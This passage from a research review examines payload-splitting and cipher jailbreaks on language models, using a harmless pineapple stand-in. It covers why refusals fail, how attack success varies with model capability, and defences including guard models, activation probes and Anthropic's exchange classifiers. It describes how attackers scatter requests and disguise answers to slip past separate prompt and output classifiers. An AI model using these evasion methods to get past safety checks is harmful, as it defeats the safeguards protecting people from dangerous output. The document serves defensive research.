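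With a split request, the user doesn't write any of the reply. But if the model writes out the restored question, it creates an opening that commits it to the task, and the same tendency could then lead it to answer. Kwon found that adding the harm signal back into the reply restored refusal for 86% of requests after a one-word opening, but for only 6% to 12% after an opening that promised detailed instructions.

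### Whether the model uses the signal

Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from probes. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, as Collu and colleagues warned, and it can also respond to a feature other than harm. In the request collection that Zhang and colleagues used, the harmful requests were longer on average than the harmless ones, and length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.654. A probe could therefore beat chance on those requests by detecting length rather than harm.

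Zhang and colleagues' own probe result, which they withdrew, had a different fault. They had tested the probe on encoded versions of its training requests. An encoded request that the model can decode produces activations similar to those for its plain version, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual requests it had already seen. Its almost perfect results on all four models were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed for the third explanation, because they did not show that the harm signal survived the disguise. When Zhang and colleagues kept the test requests out of the training set, the AUC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, lower than each probe's score on unseen requests in plain text.

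The corrected figures are weak evidence that the encoding degrades the harm signal, which would count against the third explanation for disguised requests. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this. They had only 100 requests of each kind and did not intervene on the activations. Their usual statistical checks did not catch the error, which is a reason for caution about other probe results that carry over from plain to disguised versions of the same requests.

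Kwon's study has better evidence that the model uses the harm signal. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the harm score predicted which ones it refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72. In a separate test with the strong opening, adding the harm direction to the reply restored refusal for 48% of requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. The harm signal seems to influence whether this model refuses, but only to a limited extent.

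Kwon also tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses requests because they are harmful or only because they contain alarming words. The model refused every harmful request in the test, with or without such words. It also refused 59% of harmless requests written to sound alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless ones. This is some evidence that safety training does not teach a model to react only to particular words.

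The same test led Kwon to retract an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon had based the claim on finding that the harm direction and a refusal direction were almost perpendicular. But many of the requests used to find the refusal direction were harmless ones that the model had refused because of their alarming wording, which made the two directions look less related than they were. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless requests from the same collection, so the problem may affect some of their grouping results. It is less of a threat to their steering results, where the directions had opposite effects.

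### What each explanation predicts

Four experiments on split requests could help separate the explanations. Researchers could compare silent and spoken reconstruction, or send the restored question back as a new message from the user. They could also have the model restore the question and then decide afresh whether to continue, or keep the splitting template but put the whole pineapple question inside it. The table gives the predictions, with the nearest existing test in the last column.

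| Experiment | Safety training did not cover it | The check comes too early | Harm is registered but does not lead to refusal | Nearest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request reconstructed silently or aloud | Little difference, if training covered only queries | More refusals aloud if the delay is between layers; fewer if refusal depends on the first words | Little difference if the pressure to answer is the same | *Jailbroken*, with Base64 |
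| Reconstructed text moved to a new user turn | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, unless the pressure to answer moves with it | Liu and colleagues, within a single user turn |
| Fresh decision forced after reconstruction | Still answers | Refuses | Refuses if the new decision removes the pressure | Kwon, with supplied openings |
| Template kept, request undisguised | Refuses | Refuses | Answers more often than without the template | Zhang and colleagues, with an encoding template |

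None of the studies discussed here ran any of the four tests in full on split requests, and the closest experiments do little to separate the three explanations. *Jailbroken* reports that Base64 attacks on GPT-4 worked best when both the request and the model's answer were in Base64. This suggests that readable text in a model's own reply helps it refuse, as the layer version of the timing account predicts for cases where the model writes out the reconstructed request. Refusals returned when Liu and colleagues moved the restated request into the query, but all three explanations are consistent with that result.

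For the fresh decision, Kwon measured how activations early in a normal refusal differ from those early in an attacked reply. Adding the average difference to the model's activations during replies to 100 new requests raised refusals from about zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model can evidently still refuse after an agreeable opening. But Kwon imposed the state associated with refusing rather than letting the model reconsider. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses a prompt that asks jailbroken models to reflect on safety. Placing a similar prompt just after the restored question would come closer to the experiment in the table.

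The last experiment would probably be the most useful, because only the third explanation predicts that the template will lower refusals of an undisguised request. In Zhang and colleagues' version, refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same or rose, but their template announced an encoding and did not press the model to agree. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts undisguised requests in role-play templates, which changes the context while leaving the request fixed. The same could be done with a splitting template. If the model explained how to grow a pineapple when the template contained the full question, splitting the word would have been unnecessary, and competing objectives would become the leading explanation.

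## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack this way

Payload splitting only works on a model that can put the request back together, so a more capable model gives an attacker more to work with. But it may also be better at noticing what it has put together, and refusing. To compare the two effects, it helps to break the attack's success into three parts. Let $R$ mean that the model reconstructs the request correctly, $C$ that it complies instead of refusing, and $U$ that the answer is useful to the person who asked. Then

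$$P(\text{success}) = P(R) \times P(C \mid R) \times P(U \mid R, C).$$

The middle term is the compliance rate for requests the model has reconstructed, so it excludes refusals by models that cannot read the input. The last term is the share of the resulting answers that are useful. Published attack success rates measure usefulness only roughly, because a judge can rate an answer as specific without verifying that it is correct.

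### Three imaginary models

More capable models should be better at reconstructing requests and at answering them, which helps the attacker. Only a lower compliance rate would help the defender. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row represents an imaginary model that is given the same disguised question about pineapples many times.

| Imaginary model | Reconstructs the request | Complies once it has | Answer is useful | Attack succeeds |
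|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 90% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Middling | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39.2% |
| Strong | 98% | 15% | 95% | 14.0% |

The attack works best on the mid-capability model. The weak model rarely refuses, but it seldom reconstructs the question and gives poor advice when it does. The strong model reconstructs nearly every question and knows the subject well, but it refuses to answer 85% of the questions it reconstructs.

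The attack succeeds less often against the strong model only because that model complies less often. If it complied as often as the middling one, the attack would succeed 65% of the time (0.98 × 0.70 × 0.95). To be safer than the middling model, it has to comply with less than about 42% of the requests it reconstructs, and capability alone doesn't guarantee that.

Greater capability probably no longer makes models more vulnerable to the simplest kinds of payload splitting. ChatGPT could already join two strings in 2023, so any current chat model should be able to join "pine" and "apple". Hidden letters and requests under several layers of disguise are harder to read than a split word, and so are ciphers, which provide most of the evidence on capability.

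### Reading the request

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, measured how well models decode ciphers and how often attacks on the same models succeed. They first gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash harmless sentences in ten ciphers. The models decoded about 45% of the sentences in common ciphers, 25% in less common ones and 16% in ones invented for the test. The models did worse when random characters replaced the English words, which suggests that they decode partly by guessing likely sentences.

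Handa and colleagues then disguised 50 harmful requests and sent them to the same two models and to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on at most 40% of the requests to GPT-4o with a single cipher, and on up to 78% with one cipher on top of another. GPT-4o could decode 92% of the requests under the most successful combination. None of the other models decoded more than 8% under any combination, and the attack's best success rates against them fell when the second cipher was added (from 66% to 32% for Gemini).

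Handa and colleagues conclude that models which can decode complex ciphers are more open to attack. The GPT-4o figures support this, since its decoding ability made the harder disguise usable, but they also show that adding a second cipher produced more successes by reducing refusals. GPT-4o had already decoded 98% of the requests under one of the two most successful single ciphers, so the second cipher cannot have helped by making requests easier to read. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to at most 41% of the requests it decoded with that single cipher (0.40 / 0.98), compared with at least 76% with two ciphers, even if every request it failed to decode also counted as a success ((0.78 − 0.08) / 0.92).

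The Llama results are harder to interpret. The smaller model decoded none of the requests under one combination of ciphers, but the judge still counted 46% of its answers as harmful. Handa and colleagues found that models can often infer a request from a partial decoding. They also added a sentence to each request to nudge the model toward a harmful answer, and that sentence alone succeeded 66% of the time on the smaller Llama and 48% on the larger one. It never worked on GPT-4o, so it doesn't affect the calculation above.

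Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, varied how much help the model got with decoding. Their benchmark, PHRYGE, combines ten ways of hiding a word, four harmful requests and three levels of difficulty, for a total of 120 prompts. The hardest level gives no hints, and the easiest includes the hidden word itself. The prompts include no instruction to write out the decoding, so they mostly test silent reconstruction. All six models tested refused the undisguised requests every time.

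The table shows results for one of the four requests, which was about counterfeit money. Each figure is the success rate averaged over the ten ways of hiding the word.

| Model | No hints | Some hints | Hidden word supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2% | 22% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43% | 44% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 13% | 7% |
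| Gemma-2-27B | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, behaves as the decoding argument predicts. It rarely gave a harmful answer when it had to find the word unaided, and usually gave one when the prompt supplied it. For GPT-4o the attack worked less often once the word was in plain view, presumably because the model recognised the request and refused. (This was not true of every request. In one set of tests about film piracy, GPT-4o's rate was slightly higher with the word supplied than without hints.)

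Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, was much harder to attack than Llama 3.1, with 70 billion. This was true even when neither model had to decode anything, so decoding ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Berezin and colleagues credit better safety measures in Llama 3.2, the newer generation. But its advantage depended on averaging over all the disguises. When they tried one of the most effective disguises on a larger set of requests, it succeeded 87% of the time on Llama 3.2, 91% on Llama 3.1 and 86% on GPT-4o.

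### Raising the difficulty to match the model

An attacker can choose a harder disguise for a stronger model. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) studied this with made-up codes of adjustable difficulty. For a given model, attacks succeeded most often at medium difficulty, because the model refused more often when the code was too easy and gave incoherent answers when it was too hard.

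This is the same rise and fall as in the invented example, except that the model stays fixed and the disguise changes. It weakens the argument that strong models are safe because they have passed the peak. An attacker who makes the disguise harder as models improve can stay near the peak, and safety then depends on whether the peak itself gets lower.

Huang and colleagues claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack, but their results by model don't clearly show this. The attack succeeded on 82% of 320 harmful requests with Claude 3 Haiku, 78% with the larger Claude 3 Opus and 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates were 64% for GPT-4o mini and 59% for the full GPT-4o. A request counted as a success if any of 20 to 40 attempts worked, with the number of attempts depending on the model. The Claude models differed more clearly in which code worked best, as the best attacks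 on Opus and Sonnet used a harder code than the best attack on Haiku. In these 2024 models, greater capability seems to have affected which disguise worked best more than how often the attack succeeded.

### Reasoning before the answer

More capable models may be harder to attack this way because they can check a request after decoding it. A reasoning model can write "the user is asking how to grow a pineapple" before it answers, compare this with its rules and refuse. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a training method along these lines that teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it replies.

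Reasoning should help a lot if refusal fails because the check comes too early. If refusal fails because of gaps in safety training, reasoning helps only to the extent that the model has learned to refuse requests it finds in its own reasoning. Reasoning also improves decoding, so it could make the model more likely to reconstruct a harmful request but less likely to comply with it.

*Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, which avoids the usual problem of comparing different models. In both modes, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the disguise became harder. With reasoning on, the peak was higher, at over 65%, and came at a harder disguise. Reasoning may have protected the model against the simplest disguise, but it made the attack more successful at every harder level tested.

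The result for the simplest disguise is probably the more relevant one for a question split into "pine" and "apple", and it mildly favours the defender. But it comes from a single model released in early 2025, and developers have had time since then to train models on such requests.

Handa and colleagues also found some evidence that favours the defender. All four of their models decoded one of the ciphers well, reading between 82% and 98% of requests. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 54% with the 70-billion-parameter version, 66% with Gemini and 40% with GPT-4o. They conclude that when two models decode equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. The comparison between the two Llamas is weak because the added sentence alone worked more often on the smaller model. The comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini relies on guesses about their sizes, which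 neither company has published.

### Whether the answer is any good

An attacker who gets past refusal may still receive a bad answer, because the model has to solve a puzzle while answering the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for two attacks closely related to payload splitting. Both attacks scatter the request over several segments and have the model disguise its answer.

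The attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly with no disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the more damaging attack left the model only slightly better than chance.

Relying on this loss as a safeguard would be risky. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work for general readers, calls the variation between attacks concerning because it suggests that attackers can find new ones that reduce the model's performance less. The figures also don't show how much splitting alone reduces performance. A model that joins "pine" and "apple" and then answers in ordinary English does much less extra work than one that must also write its whole answer in disguise.

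Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. Averaged over their 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, so a casual user might see larger losses.

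Some of this loss comes from failed reconstruction, because a model that misreads a question will usually get it wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions ($r = 0.79$). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. The loss was larger on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that mainly needed recall. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that required almost no reasoning. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average. A strong model may therefore answer a disguised factual question almost as well as a plain one and still do badly on a long disguised project.

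An earlier study had found no benefit from size. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, much as the imaginary company did with pineapples, so that they could check the jailbroken answers. They left refusals out of the calculation and defined the loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

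Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy, while others removed more than 90% of its accuracy in mathematics. For most attacks, the loss was similarly high in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Differences between the attacks tested probably explain much of the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers or split requests, and the attack that reduced accuracy most had a second language model rewrite the prompt. Rewriting can change the question and remove information that even a more capable model can't recover. A split request still contains every word, so a model that is good at puzzles can recover all of it. The results from Zhu and colleagues are therefore probably the better guide to payload splitting, and they suggest that capability helps the attacker.

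### Different sizes in one family

The best test of whether capability lowers the compliance rate would vary a model's size and keep its training the same. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, came fairly close by sending 400 harmful requests to each model in two open model families, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The requests were not split, so the models had little or nothing to reconstruct, and the differences mostly reflect compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

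| Model | Plain request | Request in a template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 17.4 |

The larger models were far harder to attack, but they were also safer before anyone added a template. To separate the two effects, Pal compared the odds of a harmful answer with and without the template. If $p_1$ is the success rate for plain requests and $p_2$ the rate with the template, the shift is

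$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

For the largest Qwen model, $s$ is 2.06, so the template multiplied the odds about eightfold. Across the study's twelve models, $s$ ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. It was slightly higher for small models on average, but that difference almost disappeared when Pal allowed for plausible errors by the judge. The templates therefore weakened refusals nearly as much in large models as in small ones, and the large models did better under attack mainly because they started from a lower rate.

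The models differed in more than size. Pal ran compressed versions of the small models locally and used hosted versions of the large ones, with different text-generation settings. The Llama models also come from two generations.

Other comparisons show less consistent patterns. Pal notes that HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that use a model's gradients or output probabilities to optimise the prompt. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable model in each of three families was a middle-sized one, with 9, 12 or 14 billion parameters. This resembles the rise and fall in the invented example, though *JailBound* suggests that architecture and safety training also matter.

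*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) controls for training data better by using the same data recipe at three model sizes. Average vulnerability, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. Differences in safety data can't explain that fall, so size itself seems to help at this scale. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in models that can decode much harder disguises.

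With commercial models, outsiders usually can't tell whether a larger model refuses more because it is more capable or because its developer trained it more carefully. Factors other than size could matter a lot, since attack success rates differed widely between two small open models, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, that both have between 3 and 4 billion parameters. Pal's templates succeeded on 25.4% of requests with Phi and 53.8% with Llama. On the PHRYGE request about counterfeit money, with the hidden word supplied, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on Phi and 7% on Llama.

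The two studies used different requests and judges, and PHRYGE has only four requests, so the reversal may be partly due to what they tested. It could also mean that Phi's safety training covered familiar templates well and decoding tasks badly, while Llama's did the opposite. Either way, a model's resistance to ordinary jailbreak templates is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a request it has to reassemble.

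## Whether the model can be trained to refuse, or needs a separate check

If a model joins "pine" and "apple" and explains how to grow the result, its developer can train it to judge the assembled question or add a separate check that decides whether the user receives the answer. Anthropic does both with its Claude models, but the two approaches fail under different conditions.

Training is attractive because the model has already worked out the question, so it could refuse without a separate check and with almost no extra computation. But there is little evidence that training can produce this refusal. Further training raised Tülu 3's harm gap on encoded requests, but the gap remained well below the one for plain text, and training on harmful completions made models refuse harmless requests more often. Anthropic still lists training models to resist obfuscation as a direction for future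 research.

How much a separate check helps depends partly on why refusal fails. If the template's pressure to answer overrides a harm signal inside the model, a separate classifier avoids that pressure because it doesn't have to answer the question. If the model never learned to treat the assembled question as forbidden, an outside classifier can make that judgment instead, but a probe on the model's activations may find little sign of harm. An outside classifier also has to reassemble the question itself, unless it can use what the model has already written.

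### Five places to catch a pineapple

The earliest check is a filter on the prompt. It processes the template and the fragments before the model writes anything, so it can stop the attack without risking a partial answer. But it has to either reassemble the request itself or learn to recognise messages that look like this kind of attack.

Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) built an early example of a separate check in *Granite Guardian*. Their guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or risky. To make training data, they had another language model rewrite plainly harmful requests using 24 strategies, including payload splitting. The guard model had an AUC of 0.871 on benchmarks of harmful content in general, so that figure is little guide to its performance on split requests.

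The training data also included ten types of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as those with homonyms or figurative language, but none of the types was a harmless request split into pieces. A guard model trained this way could learn that splitting is itself a sign of attack, and would then block the question about "straw" and "berry" too. Even people seem to find jailbreaks hard to label. The human annotators agreed less about them than about any other category, with an agreement score of 0.725, compared with at least 0.817 for the rest. Granite Guardian also checks only prompts for jailbreaks, though it checks answers for other kinds of harm.

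A second possibility is to have a model restate the request before any model answers it. The model then has to write out a request it might otherwise reconstruct silently, such as "how to grow a pineapple", and even a simple filter can catch that sentence. This works best if the restated request then goes to the model as a new message, without the template. Liu and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 rarely worked when the restated request was in the query, which suggests that the model would refuse it there.

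The restatement is the weak point, because the template may press the model to answer at once, or the model may restate the message too literally ("the user wants two strings joined") and leave out the pineapple. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* lists two published defences that use related ideas. Intention analysis has the model identify the purpose of a request before responding. Backtranslation starts from a draft answer, has a model guess which request would have produced it, and checks whether the original model refuses that request. Backtranslation would not need to decode the fragments, because advice about rooting a leafy crown points to a question about pineapples.

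A probe reads the model's activations instead of asking the model what it has understood. Mohammad and Bayazıt turned the rising harm signal they had measured across layers into a monitor called HERALD. It reduces the signal's curve to seven numbers, including its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it crosses a threshold, and passes them to a classifier with only 288 parameters. On a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, HERALD reached an F1 score of 98.4 when it read the activations of OLMo2-7B, while the best of four guard models scored 96.9. In the same table, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other three models, below the two best guard models, although Mohammad and Bayazıt claim that it beat all four guard models whichever model it read.

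HERALD reads only the last token of the prompt. If the model does not join "pine" and "apple" until it starts writing, the harm signal may not be present at that token. Hu and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaks before the end of the prompt, so they built a monitor, SALO, that reads a block of layers at many tokens. SALO works well against jailbreak strings placed after a request, because they cannot change what the model computed while it processed the request. It detected more than 85% of such attacks, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in a set designed to sound alarming. A split request gives SALO fewer useful tokens, because the forbidden meaning cannot exist at any token before the last fragment.

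An output classifier checks the model's answer, regardless of how the request was delivered. If it is meant to block advice on growing pineapples, it blocks an answer that explains how to twist off the crown and root it in a pot, even if the request was split into pieces. This makes it a strong defence against the simplest form of the attack. The attacker can get round it by disguising the answer as well. If the attacker has asked the model to call a pineapple a "lantern" and its crown a "wick", the classifier receives advice about planting wicks.

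An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. The prompt contains the meaning of "lantern" and the answer contains instructions for growing one, so the classifier has the information it needs to connect them. It can still miss a disguise it cannot decode, and reading both texts takes more compute than reading one.

### Why separate checks on the prompt and the answer failed

Anthropic learned the difference between separate and joint checks from attacks on its own system. In 2025 it introduced Constitutional Classifiers, named after a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses these rules to generate the classifiers' training examples. The first version had one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the answer. Anthropic reported that this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to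 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested that design further and found two kinds of attack that got through. In what they call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a request across segments of a longer text, such as the functions in a codebase, and the prompt classifier doesn't flag them. The attacker can then have the model disguise its answer, and the output classifier, which has no access to the prompt, passes that too. In the pineapple example, one classifier would receive a codebase with some stray mentions of fruit and the other would receive text about wicks, so each could reasonably pass its half of the conversation and the attack would still succeed.

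Their exchange classifier replaces both. It first judges the prompt alone, as the old prompt classifier did. It then judges the conversation again after each batch of tokens the model writes, and a flag at any point blocks the rest of the reply. Caching stores the computation already done on earlier text, which keeps the compute needed for these repeated judgments manageable.

Cunningham and colleagues expected an improvement on split requests because they had noticed that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the model begins to reply. The model tends to reassemble the fragments in ways that resemble ciphers the classifier can already block. So with spoken reconstruction, the classifier can read the reassembled request in the model's reply and doesn't have to piece it together itself. With silent reconstruction, the classifier has to wait for the answer, which it can then compare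 with the prompt.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. It was the same kind of classifier as the one that had checked prompts, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, but it now received the replies as well. The old system had used a smaller model to check replies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the added context from that of the more capable model. The larger model is also why the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

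### What the bounty hunters found

Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by paying people up to $35,000 to break them. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

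Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four of the attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

Two vulnerabilities are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the new classifier were no better than the old pair, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the classifier matters more than the model it protects. The figures combine vulnerabilities of every kind, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from catching reconstruction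 attacks.

### Screening everything cheaply

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues adopted a two-stage design. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the first version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. The two-stage design, a newer model and a more efficient implementation together reduced computation to 27.8% of what the original pair used. Attackers found vulnerabilities at about the same rate as with the exchange classifier alone.

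They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. At each token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at that token, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score in brackets into a probability of harm. During training, they average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot label a whole exchange as harmful.

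Training such a probe raises a problem that split requests show clearly. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge each exchange as it unfolds. Suppose one exchange asks about "pine" and "apple" and another about "straw" and "berry", with the same template and the same opening to the reply. One has the label harmful and the other harmless. An ordinary training objective would push the probe toward a probability of 50% throughout the shared text, although nothing in that text is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's contribution to the training loss by

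$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens with high scores count most, and tokens that the probe considers harmless count for almost nothing. The probe can then give the shared template a low score without penalty and a high score to the text that follows once the pineapple appears. A confident alarm in the strawberry exchange would carry a large weight and a large penalty.

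The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In testing, the best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, nearly as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

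In the final system, the probe screens all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's exchanges and passes about 5.5% to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of their scores,

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the original pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
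|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic estimates that this system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Across the three systems that check the whole exchange, attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the two approaches were equally secure, a difference this large in favour of checking the whole exchange would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The combined results are better evidence than any single comparison, although the questions and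 rewards changed between rounds, and queries from the same attacker are not independent.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% lower than the original system's. In the paper, this figure is the share of all traffic that the system refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The paper's version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% did not come from the new architecture.

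### Tests beyond the bounty programme

Anthropic ran these tests, and its own paper shows that attackers can do more than the tests found. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker only needs to know whether the system blocked each message. Zhu and colleagues later ran the same attack on three Claude models with the latest exchange classifier, and between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got through, with less than 5% loss of capability.

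*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that searches for text that stops the classifier from flagging a message. The attack does not rely on splitting the request, so its success doesn't show that exchange classifiers fail against reconstruction. It does show that the one vulnerability participants found in 198,000 attempts is not a measure of how many weaknesses exist. Developing the attack took about 660,000 queries. A company that looks for accounts with very many blocked messages would have a reasonable chance of detecting this, but a classifier that judges each exchange separately would not.

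Separate checks also add software that can fail. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the software around the classifier could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

### Changing the activations instead of blocking the answer

A developer can also change a model's activations without retraining it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a defence that tries to undo a jailbreak template's effect on those activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, so that each feature is easier to interpret than the original numbers.

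The researchers ran the same harmful request through a model alone and inside a jailbreak template, then compared the features at the request's own tokens. They kept the features that the template shifted consistently. When the model is in use, the defence shifts them back:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta).$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, $\Delta$ is the average difference between the plain request and the one in the template, $m$ selects the features to change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In Llama 3.1, the template weakened all 25 top-ranked features, and 19 of them disappeared. This fits the idea that templates suppress something the model would otherwise detect, although the researchers found many of these features hard to interpret.

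The method can learn only from templates that contain the request word for word, because it has to match the tokens. Split requests have no intact copy to match, so the researchers kept automated payload splitting out of the training data and used it as one of seven unfamiliar test attacks, alongside five kinds of persuasion. On those attacks as a group, the defence balanced safety and usefulness better than two methods that adjust the activations directly. The researchers report no separate figure for split requests, and the pooled result could have improved even if the result for split requests did not change.

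The overall results, which cover both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, show how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness. The researchers scored safety from 0 to 100 and looked for the safest setting that lowered none of three measures of usefulness by more than 10 points.

| Model | Safety, no defence | Safety, sparse-autoencoder defence | Safety, filter on the prompt | Instruction following, before and after the defence |
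|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 84.3 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 82.5 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

The filter in the table is OpenAI's moderation service, and at this setting it did better than the defence on every model. The comparison favours the filter, because it doesn't count any harmless requests the filter would block. Stronger settings raised the defence's safety score to about 99, but the models' fluency fell from about 100 to 20 or less, and a model that writes gibberish would score as safe anyway.

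The main loss at moderate settings was in instruction following, and the researchers found that safety and instruction following moved in opposite directions across all four models. This matters especially for split requests, because the attack depends on the model following its instructions. A defence that makes the model worse at following unusual instructions may stop the attack but also make the model worse at similar legitimate tasks.

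### The cost to people with harmless puzzles

Programmers often join strings, and teachers write acrostics. Someone debugging a script may paste in several variables and ask what the combined text means. A check that reacts to the template would refuse these people along with the attackers, and the overall refusal rate might hardly change. If one message in 10,000 were a harmless puzzle of this sort, refusing every one of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate.

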